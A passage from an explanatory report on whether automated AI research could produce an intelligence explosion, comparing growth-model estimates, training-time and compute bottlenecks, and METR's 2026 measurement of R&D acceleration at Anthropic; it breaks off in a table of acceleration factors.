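While r determines whether progress speeds up, λ and β also affect how sharply it does so. If λ is 0.3 and β is 0.25, r is still 1.2, but ten doublings take 26 months instead of 22.

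### Estimating r from past progress

Researchers can estimate r without measuring λ or β separately. If software efficiency has grown at a steady rate while research has also grown, the boost from more research must have cancelled out the growing difficulty. That means λ times the growth rate of R equals β times the growth rate of S, and so:

r = λ/β = growth rate of S ÷ growth rate of R

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) applies this to language models. It pools four estimates of efficiency growth and gets 0.92 a year on a logarithmic scale, or about 2.5 times a year. It measures research input by the number of staff at leading AI companies, which has grown by 0.86 a year on the same scale, or about 2.4 times. Dividing efficiency growth by staff growth gives 1.07.

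He compares it with earlier estimates. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) studied computer chess, Ho and Whitfill (2025) studied language models and computer vision, and Eth and Davidson (2025) compared several fields. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, started from past data and adjusted it for limited computing power and for AI becoming smarter over time. The last column below shows how long ten doublings would take at each central estimate, assuming the first doubling takes three months and β is 0.5.

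| Estimate | r | Range | Ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | 40 months |
| Tadepalli, language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 27 months |
| Davidson and Houlden | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | 22 months |
| Ho and Whitfill, computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | 21 months |
| Ho and Whitfill, language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | 11 months |
| Eth and Davidson, several fields | none given | 1–4 | 30 months or less |

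Most of the central estimates are above 1, but most of the ranges extend below it, so the data don't establish whether progress would accelerate.

Much of the uncertainty comes from measuring efficiency. One of Tadepalli's four sources is based on the falling price of getting a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science. After allowing for cheaper hardware, it puts efficiency growth at 1.17 a year. Another is based on retraining old model designs with and without particular innovations. It accounted for a gain of nearly 7,000 times between 2012 and 2023, but only a factor of about 2.6 came from changes whose benefit doesn't depend on the size of the training run, which works out at 0.09 a year. Dividing these rates by the same growth in staff gives an r of about 1.4 for the first source and about 0.1 for the second.

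The second source matters for a software explosion because the stock of chips would by definition be fixed. If past efficiency gains needed ever larger training runs, a company that stopped adding chips might not be able to repeat them. But researchers may have found methods that suit large runs because they expected large runs, and they might find different ones if they had to.

### Davidson and Houlden's simulation

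Davidson and Houlden asked how much AI would progress once it had taken over all AI research. Their simulation starts when a company can replace each human researcher with 30 equally able AI systems that think 30 times as fast, which multiplies its research labour by 900. They assume that the stock of chips stays fixed and that nobody pauses the work to understand the results or check that they are safe.

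Three inputs determine the outcome. The first is how much faster software progress becomes on the day AI takes over the research. Davidson and Houlden chose a range of 2 to 32 times, with a median of 8. Multiplying research labour by 900 makes progress only eight times faster because researchers duplicate each other's work and experiments also need chips. Over that increase in labour, λ is effectively about 0.3, so an r of 1.2 would produce the gentler of the two accelerations described above.

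Part of the evidence for this range is a survey of five researchers, who estimated that overall AI progress would speed up by 2 to 20 times, with an average estimate of 5. Davidson and Houlden convert this average to a tenfold speed-up in software because they attribute half of recent AI progress to software and half to additional compute. When the five researchers estimated each source of improvement separately, their answers implied a 28-fold speed-up.

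For the second input, r, they used a range of 0.4 to 3.6 and gave a 60% chance that progress would keep accelerating at first.

The third input is a ceiling on how efficient software can become, estimated partly by comparison with human learning. Davidson and Houlden suppose that the AI that takes over research needed 10^28 FLOP to train. This is ten thousand times the lifetime anchor, so software could become ten thousand times more efficient before AI learned with as little compute as a person. They add a guess at how far AI could surpass human learning with better data and algorithms, which brings the total possible improvement to between 10^6 and 10^16 times. In the simulation, r falls by the same amount with every doubling and reaches zero at the ceiling. If r starts at 1.2, it drops below 1 after a sixth of the doublings to the ceiling, and progress then slows.

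The results are in years of AI progress at the recent pace, counting both software and chips. For scale, ChatGPT came about three years after GPT-2.

| Progress | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years' worth | about 60% | about 40% |
| At least 10 years' worth | about 20% | about 10% |

The one-year results depend surprisingly little on feedback. Software provides only half of normal progress, so fitting three years of overall progress into one takes six years' worth of software progress. A speed-up of six times would achieve this even if the pace then stayed constant, and a speed-up of 20 times would achieve ten years of overall progress. Davidson and Houlden assume that the speed-up is equally likely to fall in each doubling between 2 and 32, which gives a 60% chance of reaching six times and a 17% chance of reaching 20. The simulation's results are almost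 the same, so the cases in which progress accelerates and those in which it slows roughly cancel out over a year. Feedback matters more over four months. With a constant pace, the chance of three years' progress in that time would be 21% instead of the simulation's 40%, and ten years' progress would be impossible.

The percentages are more precise than the evidence for them. By the same arithmetic, if the largest possible speed-up were 16 times instead of 32, the constant-pace chances for one year would fall from 60% to 47% and from 17% to zero. The five researchers' answers differ by a factor of ten, which is too much to justify choosing one upper limit over the other.

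Davidson and Houlden call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation, warn that its output is only as good as its inputs, and say the exact numbers should not be trusted. They consider the distance to the ceiling the most uncertain input. The model also assumes smooth progress, so it leaves out both a radically better kind of AI and a sudden end to progress with current methods. It keeps the number of chips fixed, which probably makes the results too low, since companies would keep buying more. Davidson and Houlden do defend a looser conclusion, that AI progress averaged over a year could easily be more than three times as fast as now and might be more than ten times as fast, but would not be 30 times as fast without a major new paradigm.

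### Whether the loop already sustains itself

AI does not yet do all the research, so we can't tell from r alone whether progress is self-reinforcing today. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test for the present, which counts an acceleration as self-sustaining if AI progress would keep speeding up with no growth in human researchers, chips or any other outside input. Even fully automated research would not guarantee this if r were below 1.

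Their loop has an additional step. Better algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI adds to research effort, and more research effort finds better algorithms. To measure capability, they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. The loop sustains itself if the product of three quantities is greater than 1:

r × (growth in research effort per index point) × (index points per unit of growth in efficiency) > 1

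Cunningham and colleagues estimate that efficiency and research inputs have both been tripling every year, which makes r equal to 1. They use past models to estimate the third quantity at 6.5, which means that doubling efficiency raises the index by about 4.5 points. The second quantity must then be greater than 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher on the index than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make a company's research about 15% more productive.

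Nobody has measured this directly, and the available figures allow only a rough estimate. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time, it was unclear whether AI made programmers faster at all. By April 2026, Anthropic's technical staff were reporting that AI made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point, below the 15% threshold, which would have required a roughly tenfold gain.

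The 9% is probably too high as an average. Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold figure very likely an overestimate. It also describes work that people do, while research also needs experiments that better programmers can't speed up as much. But an average wouldn't show a recent increase. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last eight points, it would amount to 19% a point, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the return is rising, and they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

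Their conclusion also depends on how fast algorithms have been improving, and they cite estimates from 2.5 to 10 times a year for leading models. If research inputs still triple each year, the slower rate raises the threshold to 18% a point, while the faster one lowers it to 7%. At 7%, the loop would already be sustaining itself if the reported fourfold gain was real. But inputs have probably been growing faster than threefold a year recently, which would raise the threshold again. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for AI coding had increased a hundredfold in six months.

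The loop could pass the threshold and later fall back below it, because AI might improve only some parts of model training. Suppose training consists of two necessary steps that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only the second. Cutting that step's compute to zero would double overall efficiency, and then the loop would have nothing left to improve. Some gains also have natural limits. For example, a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect growth spurts, in which the loop sustains itself for a while and then stalls.

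An acceleration could also be narrow. AI may get rapidly better at tasks whose answers a computer can check, including much of AI research, without improving as much at running a business or treating a patient. Getting better at checkable tasks is enough for AI to keep improving AI. The rest of the economy might change little, at least until the narrow system discovered a more general method, such as a way to learn efficiently on the job.

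The calculation leaves out the extra revenue from more capable AI, which companies can spend on chips, data and staff. This spending could let progress sustain itself even if the research loop were weaker. On the figures above, the research loop's strength is at most 9% × 6.5, or about 0.56, so the spending would have to add at least 0.44 to reach the threshold of 1. Cunningham and colleagues have too little data to say whether it does, and they expect it to work more slowly than the research loop.

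### Naam's larger shortfall

By Cunningham and colleagues' figures, making the loop less than twice as strong would be enough for it to sustain itself. Naam (2026), a usually optimistic technology writer, estimates in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* that it would need to be five to ten times as strong. Naam illustrates the loop's strength with Cunningham and colleagues' model, so the estimates differ mainly because of the numbers put into it. With Cunningham and colleagues' other values unchanged, a shortfall of five to ten times would mean that AI had made research only about 1.3 to 1.6 times as productive over the 16 index points, instead of four times.

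A figure that low is plausible. Cunningham and colleagues also cite a survey of technical workers by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, whose respondents said AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. Using those answers instead of Anthropic's fourfold gain implies a shortfall of three and a half to seven times. Whether the shortfall looks small or large therefore depends mostly on which self-reports one believes, and self-reports are weak evidence either way.

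Naam's other reasons for doubt are that AI research has diminishing returns, that keeping up the current pace takes exponentially more money and compute, and that in OpenAI's data, AI automates only short pieces of the research process. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam considers how much the number of AI researchers matters. In the experiments he reviews, additional agents working in parallel solved problems faster, but the gain on harder problems shrank quickly and sometimes nearly stopped.

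If that also holds for AI research, it undermines the growth equation's basic assumption that λ stays the same however many researchers there are. At a λ of 0.6, a thousand times as many agents make progress 63 times as fast. If adding agents stops helping after the first hundred, λ falls towards zero as the population grows, and r falls with it. But Naam's evidence comes from many copies of one model working on set problems. A research programme has thousands of loosely connected problems, so it may be easier to divide among agents than a single hard problem.

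The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas have also modelled the loop. According to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, they found that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. This makes an explosion less likely, but it only means that β is above zero, which the growth equation already assumes. An explosion depends on whether λ is larger than β. In a reply that Noahpinion also reports, Dwarkesh Patel points out that AI went from failing to add four-digit numbers in 2023 to solving research problems in mathematics in 2026. He thinks AI research is similar enough to mathematics for the same sudden change to happen there. If he is right, a measurement of the loop's strength this year is a poor guide to its strength next year.

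### Efficiency and capability as separate conditions

An equation with only one S implies that enough poor researchers can substitute for a good one. Tadepalli, of the research organisation GovAI, objects that some number of first-year computing students would then do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. He therefore divides progress into capability, which is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency, which is how much of this work a given amount of compute can do.

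If only efficiency improves, AI needs less and less compute for the tasks it can already do, but people still have to do the others. For example, a model that writes code in seconds is of limited help to a team that needs a week to decide what to build. If only capability improves, the same chips have to cover more tasks, which leaves less AI labour for each. Tadepalli shows that an explosion requires the returns on both efficiency and capability to be above 1. A high return on one can't make up for a low return on the other, because the lower return determines the pace in the long run.

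The efficiency return is his r of 1.07. For capability, he uses METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that an AI system has a 50% chance of completing. The horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and he attributes 46% of this growth to software. He calculates from the lengths of METR's test tasks that each doubling automates about 60% of the work that AI can't yet do. For example, if people still did half the work, one doubling would leave them 20% and the next 8%. After adjusting for how well AI's work can substitute for people's, he gets a return of 3.45.

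Capability is therefore improving comfortably fast enough on his central figures, and efficiency only just. When he varied all the inputs across their plausible ranges, he got these results:

| | Share of simulations |
|---|---|
| Both returns above 1 (an explosion) | 49% |
| Only capability above 1 | 37% |
| Only efficiency above 1 | 7% |
| Neither above 1 | 7% |

Tadepalli stresses that 49% is not the probability of an explosion, since he chose the input ranges to cover the published evidence. He puts more weight on the finding that efficiency is the more likely obstacle, as it was the lower of the two returns in 80% of the simulations. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth led to an explosion, while 85% of those in the fastest fifth did. Knowing the growth rate of efficiency would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than knowing all the other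 inputs together.

The capability figure is weaker than it looks because it assumes that research tasks vary in length in the same way as METR's test tasks, and that AI fails at tasks because they are long. Some of the hardest decisions in research take little time. An AI system that can write code for ten hours may still choose badly between two projects, a decision that may take a senior researcher ten minutes. If so, people would remain a bottleneck for longer than the time horizon suggests.

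Tadepalli's model also leaves out the compute that experiments need. It treats AI with better judgement than any human researcher only as an efficiency gain, and it assumes that people always do some of the work. Because of that last assumption, the model doesn't suit the scenario that Davidson and Houlden simulate, in which people do none of the work.

### Assumptions that separate the conclusions

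The differences between these models are smaller than they appear. The strength of the loop is r multiplied by the percentage rise in research effort from each 1% gain in software efficiency, and the loop sustains itself when this product reaches 1.

| | r | Rise in research for 1% more efficiency | Strength of the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson and Houlden, after full automation | 1.2 | 1% | 1.2 |
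| Tadepalli, if capability keeps pace | 1.07 | 1% in the long run | 1.07 |
| Cunningham and colleagues, since early 2025 | 1 | up to 0.56% | up to 0.56 |
| Naam, current AI | not separated | not separated | 0.1–0.2 |

The three values of r are effectively the same, given their margins of error. Most of the difference in the conclusions comes from how much of the research AI does. Davidson and Houlden assume it does all of it, while Cunningham and colleagues look at a period in which people still did most of it. One can consistently believe that the loop is too weak today and that it would probably accelerate once AI took over. Tadepalli's figure of 49% is lower because it requires a second condition. The efficiency condition alone held in 56% of his simulations, close to Davidson and Houlden's 60%.

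Ord and Tadepalli disagree about what an efficiency model leaves out. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, considers such a model something of a lower bound, because AI could also work on making its successors smarter, and would do so whenever that helped more. Tadepalli thinks that modeling efficiency alone makes an explosion look too likely. They are describing different starting points. Ord's view fits an AI system that can already do every part of research, where greater intelligence helps but isn't required. Tadepalli's fits a system that can't yet do every part and needs greater intelligence, which extra copies won't replace. Companies in 2026 are in the second situation, so Tadepalli's condition is more relevant for now.

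### Generation time

If r stays above 1, the growth equation predicts infinitely many doublings in a finite time, which mathematicians call a singularity. In the first example, each doubling takes 7% less time than the last, so infinitely many would take 45 months. Hardly anyone expects efficiency to become infinite, and Ord argues that the equation becomes inaccurate well before that point because it treats improvement as continuous. AI actually improves in steps, because somebody has to design, train and test a new system before it can work on the next one. Ord calls the time this takes the generation time.

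If the generation time has a minimum, only a finite number of generations fit into any finite period. Each adds a finite amount, however large, so a singularity is impossible. A singularity requires generation times to shrink towards zero so quickly that infinitely many of them add up to a finite period. The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described such a case in 1985, in which AI designs computer chips and each generation thinks twice as fast as the last. If the first generation takes two years, the second takes one year, the third takes six months, and the infinite series adds up to four years. But if the second generation takes half as long as the first, the third a third as long, and so on, the total grows without limit and no singularity occurs.

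Growth can still be faster than exponential without a singularity, and Ord regards this as the normal result once steps take time. For example, if AI improves by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, its growth rate is rising but would never become infinite if the pattern continued.

Ord thinks a minimum generation time is very likely, which suggests that an explosion would come in phases. Growth would speed up as AI took over from people and shortened each generation, settle at a fast but steady rate once generations could get no shorter, and level off near some limit. In the example with r at 1.2, if every doubling needs a new generation and no generation can take less than a month, the minimum takes effect at the seventeenth doubling, about 30 months after the start. Efficiency then doubles every month, which is still about a 4,000-fold increase each year. The minimum depends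 largely on how long it takes to train a new model.

Ord also doubts that companies could tell from their own data whether an explosion had begun. Whether growth becomes infinite depends on the whole future course of the curve, which can't be inferred from part of it without assuming a particular formula. Measuring whether the loop strength is above or below 1 gives evidence for or against an explosion, but it isn't conclusive, and small errors near that threshold change the answer. He would also look at how the strength has been changing and how far companies can shorten a generation.

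How fast AI appears to improve also depends on the measure. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly on the usual rating scale, but that scale is logarithmic, so their odds of beating a given opponent have grown exponentially. METR's time horizon could become infinite without AI becoming infinitely intelligent, because an infinite horizon would mean only that AI no longer failed at the kind of tasks METR uses. Such an AI might still learn more slowly from experience than a person does.

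The difference between a singularity and rapid growth may not matter much to human supervisors. Ord points out that a constant tenfold speed-up, with no explosion, would fit ten years of research into each year.

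## How training time and computing power limit the pace

A better training method doesn't speed up AI research until someone has trained a model with it. The generation time therefore can't be shorter than the training time, a limit the growth equation ignores. In its basic form, the equation also counts only research labour, although researchers need chips to test their ideas.

### Training each generation from scratch

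Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates that training a leading model takes about three months and that major releases come one to two years apart. Training is a small part of that gap today, but its share would grow if only the research got faster. Suppose a company spends 15 months on research and three on training for each generation, or 18 months in total. If AI did the research ten times as fast, it would take six weeks, and each generation would take four and a half months, making overall progress only four times as fast. Even with instant research, the company could train only four generations a year, one after another.

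Runs can get shorter, though, because a more efficient algorithm can produce an equally good model with less compute. The table shows what happens if the first run takes three months and each later run is a fixed percentage shorter than the one before.

| Each run shorter by | Tenth run | Ten runs together | Any number of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3 months | 30 months | no limit |
| 10% | 5 weeks | 20 months | under 30 months |
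| 20% | 12 days | 13 months | under 15 months |
| 50% | 4 hours | 6 months | under 6 months |

In the earlier example with r at 1.2, ten doublings of software efficiency took 22 months. If every doubling needs a new model and research stops during training, the total rises to 52 months when each training run takes three months, or 36 months when each run is 20% shorter than the last. But companies don't stop research while a model trains. If the old model keeps working on the next generation during training, and there are enough chips for both, the total is about 27 months, with training adding five months instead of 14.

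This example ignores the compute lost when training runs get shorter. A run that is 20% shorter on the same chips uses 20% less compute, so the algorithms must be 25% more efficient just to produce an equally good model. That uses up about a third of each doubling of software, leaving less to make the model smarter. Forethought accounts for this in a simple calculation. In its central case, software has to double about five times before the pace of software progress doubles. Halving the training time as well takes a sixth doubling, so acceleration takes about 20% longer. Retraining slows the most explosive scenarios the most. If the pace would otherwise have doubled with every doubling of software, it now doubles with every two.

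Forethought also built a spreadsheet model, which gives a much longer delay than the simple calculation. It starts on the day AI takes over all the research, when software progress is already about ten times as fast as now. With one set of inputs, software efficiency becomes infinite after five months if improvements take effect at once. If they require training, it takes 16 months when the first run took 100 days, and ten months when it took 30. Infinity isn't a realistic end point, so the ratios between these times matter more than the dates. The delay is longer because the spreadsheet assumes that automation arrives suddenly, while runs are still long, whereas the simple calculation assumes that companies have been shortening their runs all along.

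The length of a training run would therefore be useful evidence about how fast a takeoff could be, and Ord suggests that governments might require leading companies to report it. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) point out that companies choose this length by weighing costs against the benefit of finishing early. When progress is very fast, a model that takes three months to train may be obsolete by the time it is ready, so companies have a strong reason to train for less time.

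### Updating a model instead of replacing it

A company could also keep training its existing model instead of starting again. Forethought's spreadsheet is based on this approach, with chips continuing to train one model as methods improve. The 16-month figure is optimistic because a model with a new internal structure usually can't reuse an old model's parameters, and further training tends to damage earlier skills, as the experiments on continual learning showed. Restarting for every generation would probably take longer.

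Developers can also improve a model after pretraining by fine-tuning it, writing better prompts, or building better scaffolding, the software that lets it use tools and break a job into steps. Eth and Davidson cite an analysis which found that a single technique of this kind often improved performance in a particular field as much as increasing training compute more than fivefold, and occasionally as much as increasing it about 100-fold. Developers can make some of these changes in days.

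Ord doubts that changes made after pretraining could sustain an intelligence explosion on their own. A model that repeatedly redesigns its own scaffolding might complete each cycle in seconds, but he expects it to run out of improvements soon if the model itself never changes. Reinforcement learning can change the model more deeply, but it takes longer as developers rely on it more. Developers can probably use these methods to improve models between long training runs, but they will probably still need those runs.

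### Whether labour can replace chips

Even with shorter training runs, researchers still need to test ideas, usually by training trial models. If a company replaces 1,000 researchers with a million AI systems and adds no chips, each system has a thousandth of the compute that each researcher had for experiments. How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution between research labour and compute, which measures how easily more of one makes up for a shortage of the other. With an elasticity of zero, research needs the two in fixed proportions, so adding labour alone doesn't help, just as a second driver doesn't help in a single taxi. With an elasticity above 1, enough labour can make up for almost any shortage of chips.

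The usual formula, for labour L and compute C that start out equally important, is:

research effort = (½L^ρ + ½C^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (elasticity − 1) ÷ elasticity

Holding compute fixed and adding labour gives very different results at different elasticities:

| Elasticity | Research effort with 100 times the labour | Research effort with 10,000 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30 times | 2,550 times |
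| 1 | 10 times | 100 times |
| 0.5 | just under 2 times | just under 2 times |
| 0 | no change | no change |

If the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing power is 0.5, even unlimited labour can only double research effort when computing power is fixed. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, show that when this elasticity is below 1, a software explosion requires discoveries to make later discoveries so much easier that progress would accelerate even with a fixed number of human researchers. They consider this condition fairly implausible.

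An elasticity of exactly 1 also makes an explosion harder, because extra labour then counts only in proportion to its share of research. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* assumes that compute's share is two-thirds, which cuts the returns to labour alone by two-thirds. On that assumption, the r of 1.07 that Tadepalli calculated from staff numbers would fall to about 0.36.

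### Two estimates from the same data

Whitfill and Wu tried to infer the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers from what companies bought. They collected 27 company-years of data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that time, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. If companies responded by buying far more compute per researcher, the two are probably good substitutes.

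Their elasticity estimate was 2.58 when they measured compute in plain FLOP. It fell to −0.10 when they measured compute in experiments close to the size of the largest models, on the theory that researchers need bigger experiments as those models grow. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra labour achieves nothing without extra experiments.

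The same data can suggest that compute is a good substitute for labour or a poor one, depending on whether compute is measured in FLOP or in full-sized experiments. Suppose, for illustration, that the price of a FLOP falls by 90%, wages double, and the largest training run grows a hundredfold. Compute is then 20 times cheaper relative to researchers, but a full-sized experiment costs ten times as much as before, or five times as much relative to researchers. Suppose also that companies spend a growing share of their research money on compute. If they are buying FLOP, they are switching to something that has become cheap, so compute must be a good substitute for labour. If they are buying full-sized experiments, they are spending more on something that has become expensive, presumably because they can't do without it.

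Both estimates are very uncertain. Whitfill and Wu had no records of research compute, so they assumed that every company in every year used a third as much compute for research as for training, the ratio The Information had reported for OpenAI in 2024. This assumption holds constant the number of full-sized experiments, which is one of the things they needed to measure, and they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong. The first estimate is fragile too, falling to 1.49, with a wide margin of error, if the data start in 2020, and to 0.89 with a different way of calculating the price of compute.

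Experiments could show better than spending records how well AI labour substitutes for compute. Whitfill and Wu plan randomised trials, and *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* proposes giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets. One such trial might give similar teams different amounts of both AI labour and compute. If ten times as much AI labour helped the teams with few chips nearly as much as it helped the others, labour would be a good substitute at that scale. Training a full-sized model with each team's best method would then test whether improvements carry over from small models to large ones. If the methods from teams with few chips still worked, experiments would not have to grow with the largest models. This last step would be expensive, but Josephson, in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, identifies whether improvements carry over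 as a key point of disagreement about a software explosion.

Eth and Davidson give several reasons why a shortage of chips might not stop progress. Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for an experiment of a given size. AI researchers could catch mistakes before a trial starts, stop it as soon as the result is clear, and learn more from each one. Developers can also extrapolate from smaller experiments, as OpenAI did when it predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth as much compute.

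Running experiments of a fixed size with less computing power helps little if useful experiments have to be nearly as large as the leading models, because a company with a fixed stock of chips can then run only a fixed number of them. Extrapolating from smaller experiments is a more promising way around this limit. Whitfill and Wu's equation includes a term for how far researchers can extrapolate, but they hold it constant. If AI became better at this than people, the same chips would in effect provide more experiments. Eth and Davidson lower their estimate of r from a range of 1–4 to 0.5–2 to allow for fixed hardware. That adjustment is a judgement, and the new range extends well below the level at which progress accelerates.

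### Gains that appear only at scale

The history of language models provides some evidence about what researchers can learn from small trials. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, is the source of an often-cited estimate that better algorithms made training about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues looked for the innovations responsible in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). They removed well-known improvements from a small modern model and measured how much more compute it then needed. The improvements they tested accounted for less than a tenfold gain in small models, and adding published estimates for other improvements still left the total gain below a hundredfold.

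Much of the missing gain seems to depend on the size of the training run. The transformer, the design behind current language models, replaced an older one called the LSTM. A transformer needed about an eighth of an LSTM's compute to reach a modest level of performance, and a twenty-ninth to reach a higher level. Extending this trend to a typical large run of 2023 gives a 352-fold gain. A better balance between model size and training data adds a factor of 3.7, and also matters more in larger runs. Measured in doublings, these two changes account for 88% of the total gain that Gundlach and colleagues reconstruct. That total is 3,360-fold, about half the figure in the earlier version that Tadepalli used.

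Gains that needed ever larger training runs might not continue on a fixed stock of chips, so estimates of r based on those gains may be too high. New methods are also harder to find when their benefits depend on scale, because researchers who can run only small trials may reject the best ideas. A method could even do worse than its rivals in a small model but better in a large one.

Gundlach and colleagues show how growth in compute can look like better algorithms, using the example of a "mixture of experts", a model that uses only part of its network for each word. A series of ever-larger models of this kind appears to become 63% more efficient every year when measured against LSTMs. Each model is also about twice as efficient as an ordinary transformer, but that advantage doesn't grow. The algorithm is the same throughout the series, so the apparent progress comes entirely from larger training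 runs and the choice of an old baseline.

The evidence on small trials is mixed. Gundlach and colleagues saw the transformer's advantage grow with size, even though their largest model had only 29 million parameters, compared with GPT-3's 175 billion. A researcher who tests an idea at several small sizes can therefore sometimes spot a gain that a single test would miss. But in 2020, OpenAI researchers recommended that developers put most of their additional compute into larger models and comparatively little into more data. Later work found this was wrong, partly because the researchers' trials had been too small. DeepMind corrected the advice in 2022, after companies had presumably trained some expensive models with it.

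The estimate of 352 times is also uncertain, since it extends a trend from tiny models to training runs many thousands of times larger, and a small error in the slope would change it a lot. The study stops in 2023 and leaves out reinforcement learning. A company that already has a great many chips can still benefit fully from new methods that depend on scale, but finding them is the hard part. Eth and Davidson suggest that each increase in computing power may have given researchers a new set of easy discoveries, and that these would stop coming if computing power stopped growing.

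### Limits outside the laboratory

More chips would ease both problems, but they take time to make. Cunningham and colleagues note that shortages of power or capital could slow the growth of computing power, and Ord thinks that developing a successor to the machines that print the finest circuits could take decades. The argument that a software explosion needs no new chips is only as convincing as the evidence that labour can replace compute. A better argument is that the stock of chips would in practice keep growing. Chip research has also been very productive. Eth and Davidson cite an estimate that the cost of a calculation on AI chips halved about five times for each doubling of cumulative research spending between 2006 and 2022, though they think the estimate may be too high. AI could also design better chips for existing factories, which would be quicker than inventing a new way to make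 chips.

Data from the physical world could be scarce for longer. Ord points out that training data leave out much knowledge that is hard to put into words or depends on local circumstances. A mechanic may know from the sound of a particular pump that it is about to fail, but a model couldn't learn that sound by reading. The counterargument is that AI research takes place almost entirely on computers, so AI could keep improving at it without much of this knowledge.

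Slow feedback can delay training as well as learning on the job. A model trained by reinforcement learning to run six-month projects gets its first final score after six months, however many copies run at once. Developers can reward intermediate steps or train on shorter projects, which works if early success predicts the final result. In AI research it often does, because a model's performance improves fairly predictably with the compute used to train it. There are fewer early signs of whether a company's strategy or a new teaching method will work, so developers could build several generations of AI before anyone knew whether the first generation's plan had worked.

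## Measured acceleration inside AI companies

The growth models depend on figures that AI companies usually keep secret, such as how good their unreleased systems are and how much of the research those systems do. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, Anthropic gave METR, the non-profit that measures time horizons, access to many of these records. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, estimates that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The current rate of progress divided by the rate in an earlier period is called an acceleration factor.

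METR assigned the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff to the work and held about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team saw test scores for unreleased models, along with data on algorithms, training compute, headcount and spending on AI agents. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that the team neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models, so it relied on Anthropic's records of their performance. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let METR use its AI for free.

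Anthropic could remove any non-public information before publication, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could tell readers only that something was missing and whether a conclusion depended on it. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the removals made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he also promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of its pace within weeks. For now, outsiders can examine METR's reasoning about test scores, but they largely have to trust its judgement about what caused the acceleration.

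### How the index works

METR's main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. No single test can track several years of progress, because early models fail nearly all of it and later ones pass nearly all of it. The index combines many tests by assuming that a model's score on each one depends on the gap between the model's ability and the test's difficulty:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a × (ability − difficulty)))

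The constant a determines how sharply scores rise with ability. A model whose ability equals the test's difficulty scores 50%. Suppose a is 0.2 for two tests, an easy one with a difficulty of 130 and a hard one with a difficulty of 150:

| Model's ability | Score on the easy test | Score on the hard test |
|---|---|---|
| 130 | 50% | 2% |
| 140 | 88% | 12% |
| 150 | 98% | 50% |
| 160 | 99.8% | 88% |

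In practice, nobody knows the abilities or difficulties beforehand, so a computer looks for the values that best reproduce all the scores. If some models have scores on both tests, this puts every model on the same scale, including those with scores on only one.

The easy test is nearly useless for comparing the two best models in the table, because a ten-point difference in ability changes the score by less than two percentage points. A few badly written questions could hide a change that small. Anthropic's tests are becoming too easy in the same way, and METR lists this problem among the weaknesses of its estimate.

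### From scores to an acceleration factor

To get a growth rate, an analyst plots each model's score against a date and fits a line. Unreleased models have no launch date, so METR used the day each became available to most Anthropic employees. Fitting one line before October 2025 and another after it, then dividing the second slope by the first, gives the acceleration factor. For example, if scores rose by 15 points a year before and 28.5 points a year after:

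28.5 ÷ 15 = 1.9

This is METR's central estimate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The 15 and 28.5 are only for illustration. A year's progress at the new rate would have taken almost two years at the old one.

The result can depend heavily on where the first line stops. When Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026, it calculated the factor with three different breakpoints, which the notes *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* reproduce:

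| Last model before the change | Points a year before | Points a year after | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.8 | 29.6 | 2.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.9 |
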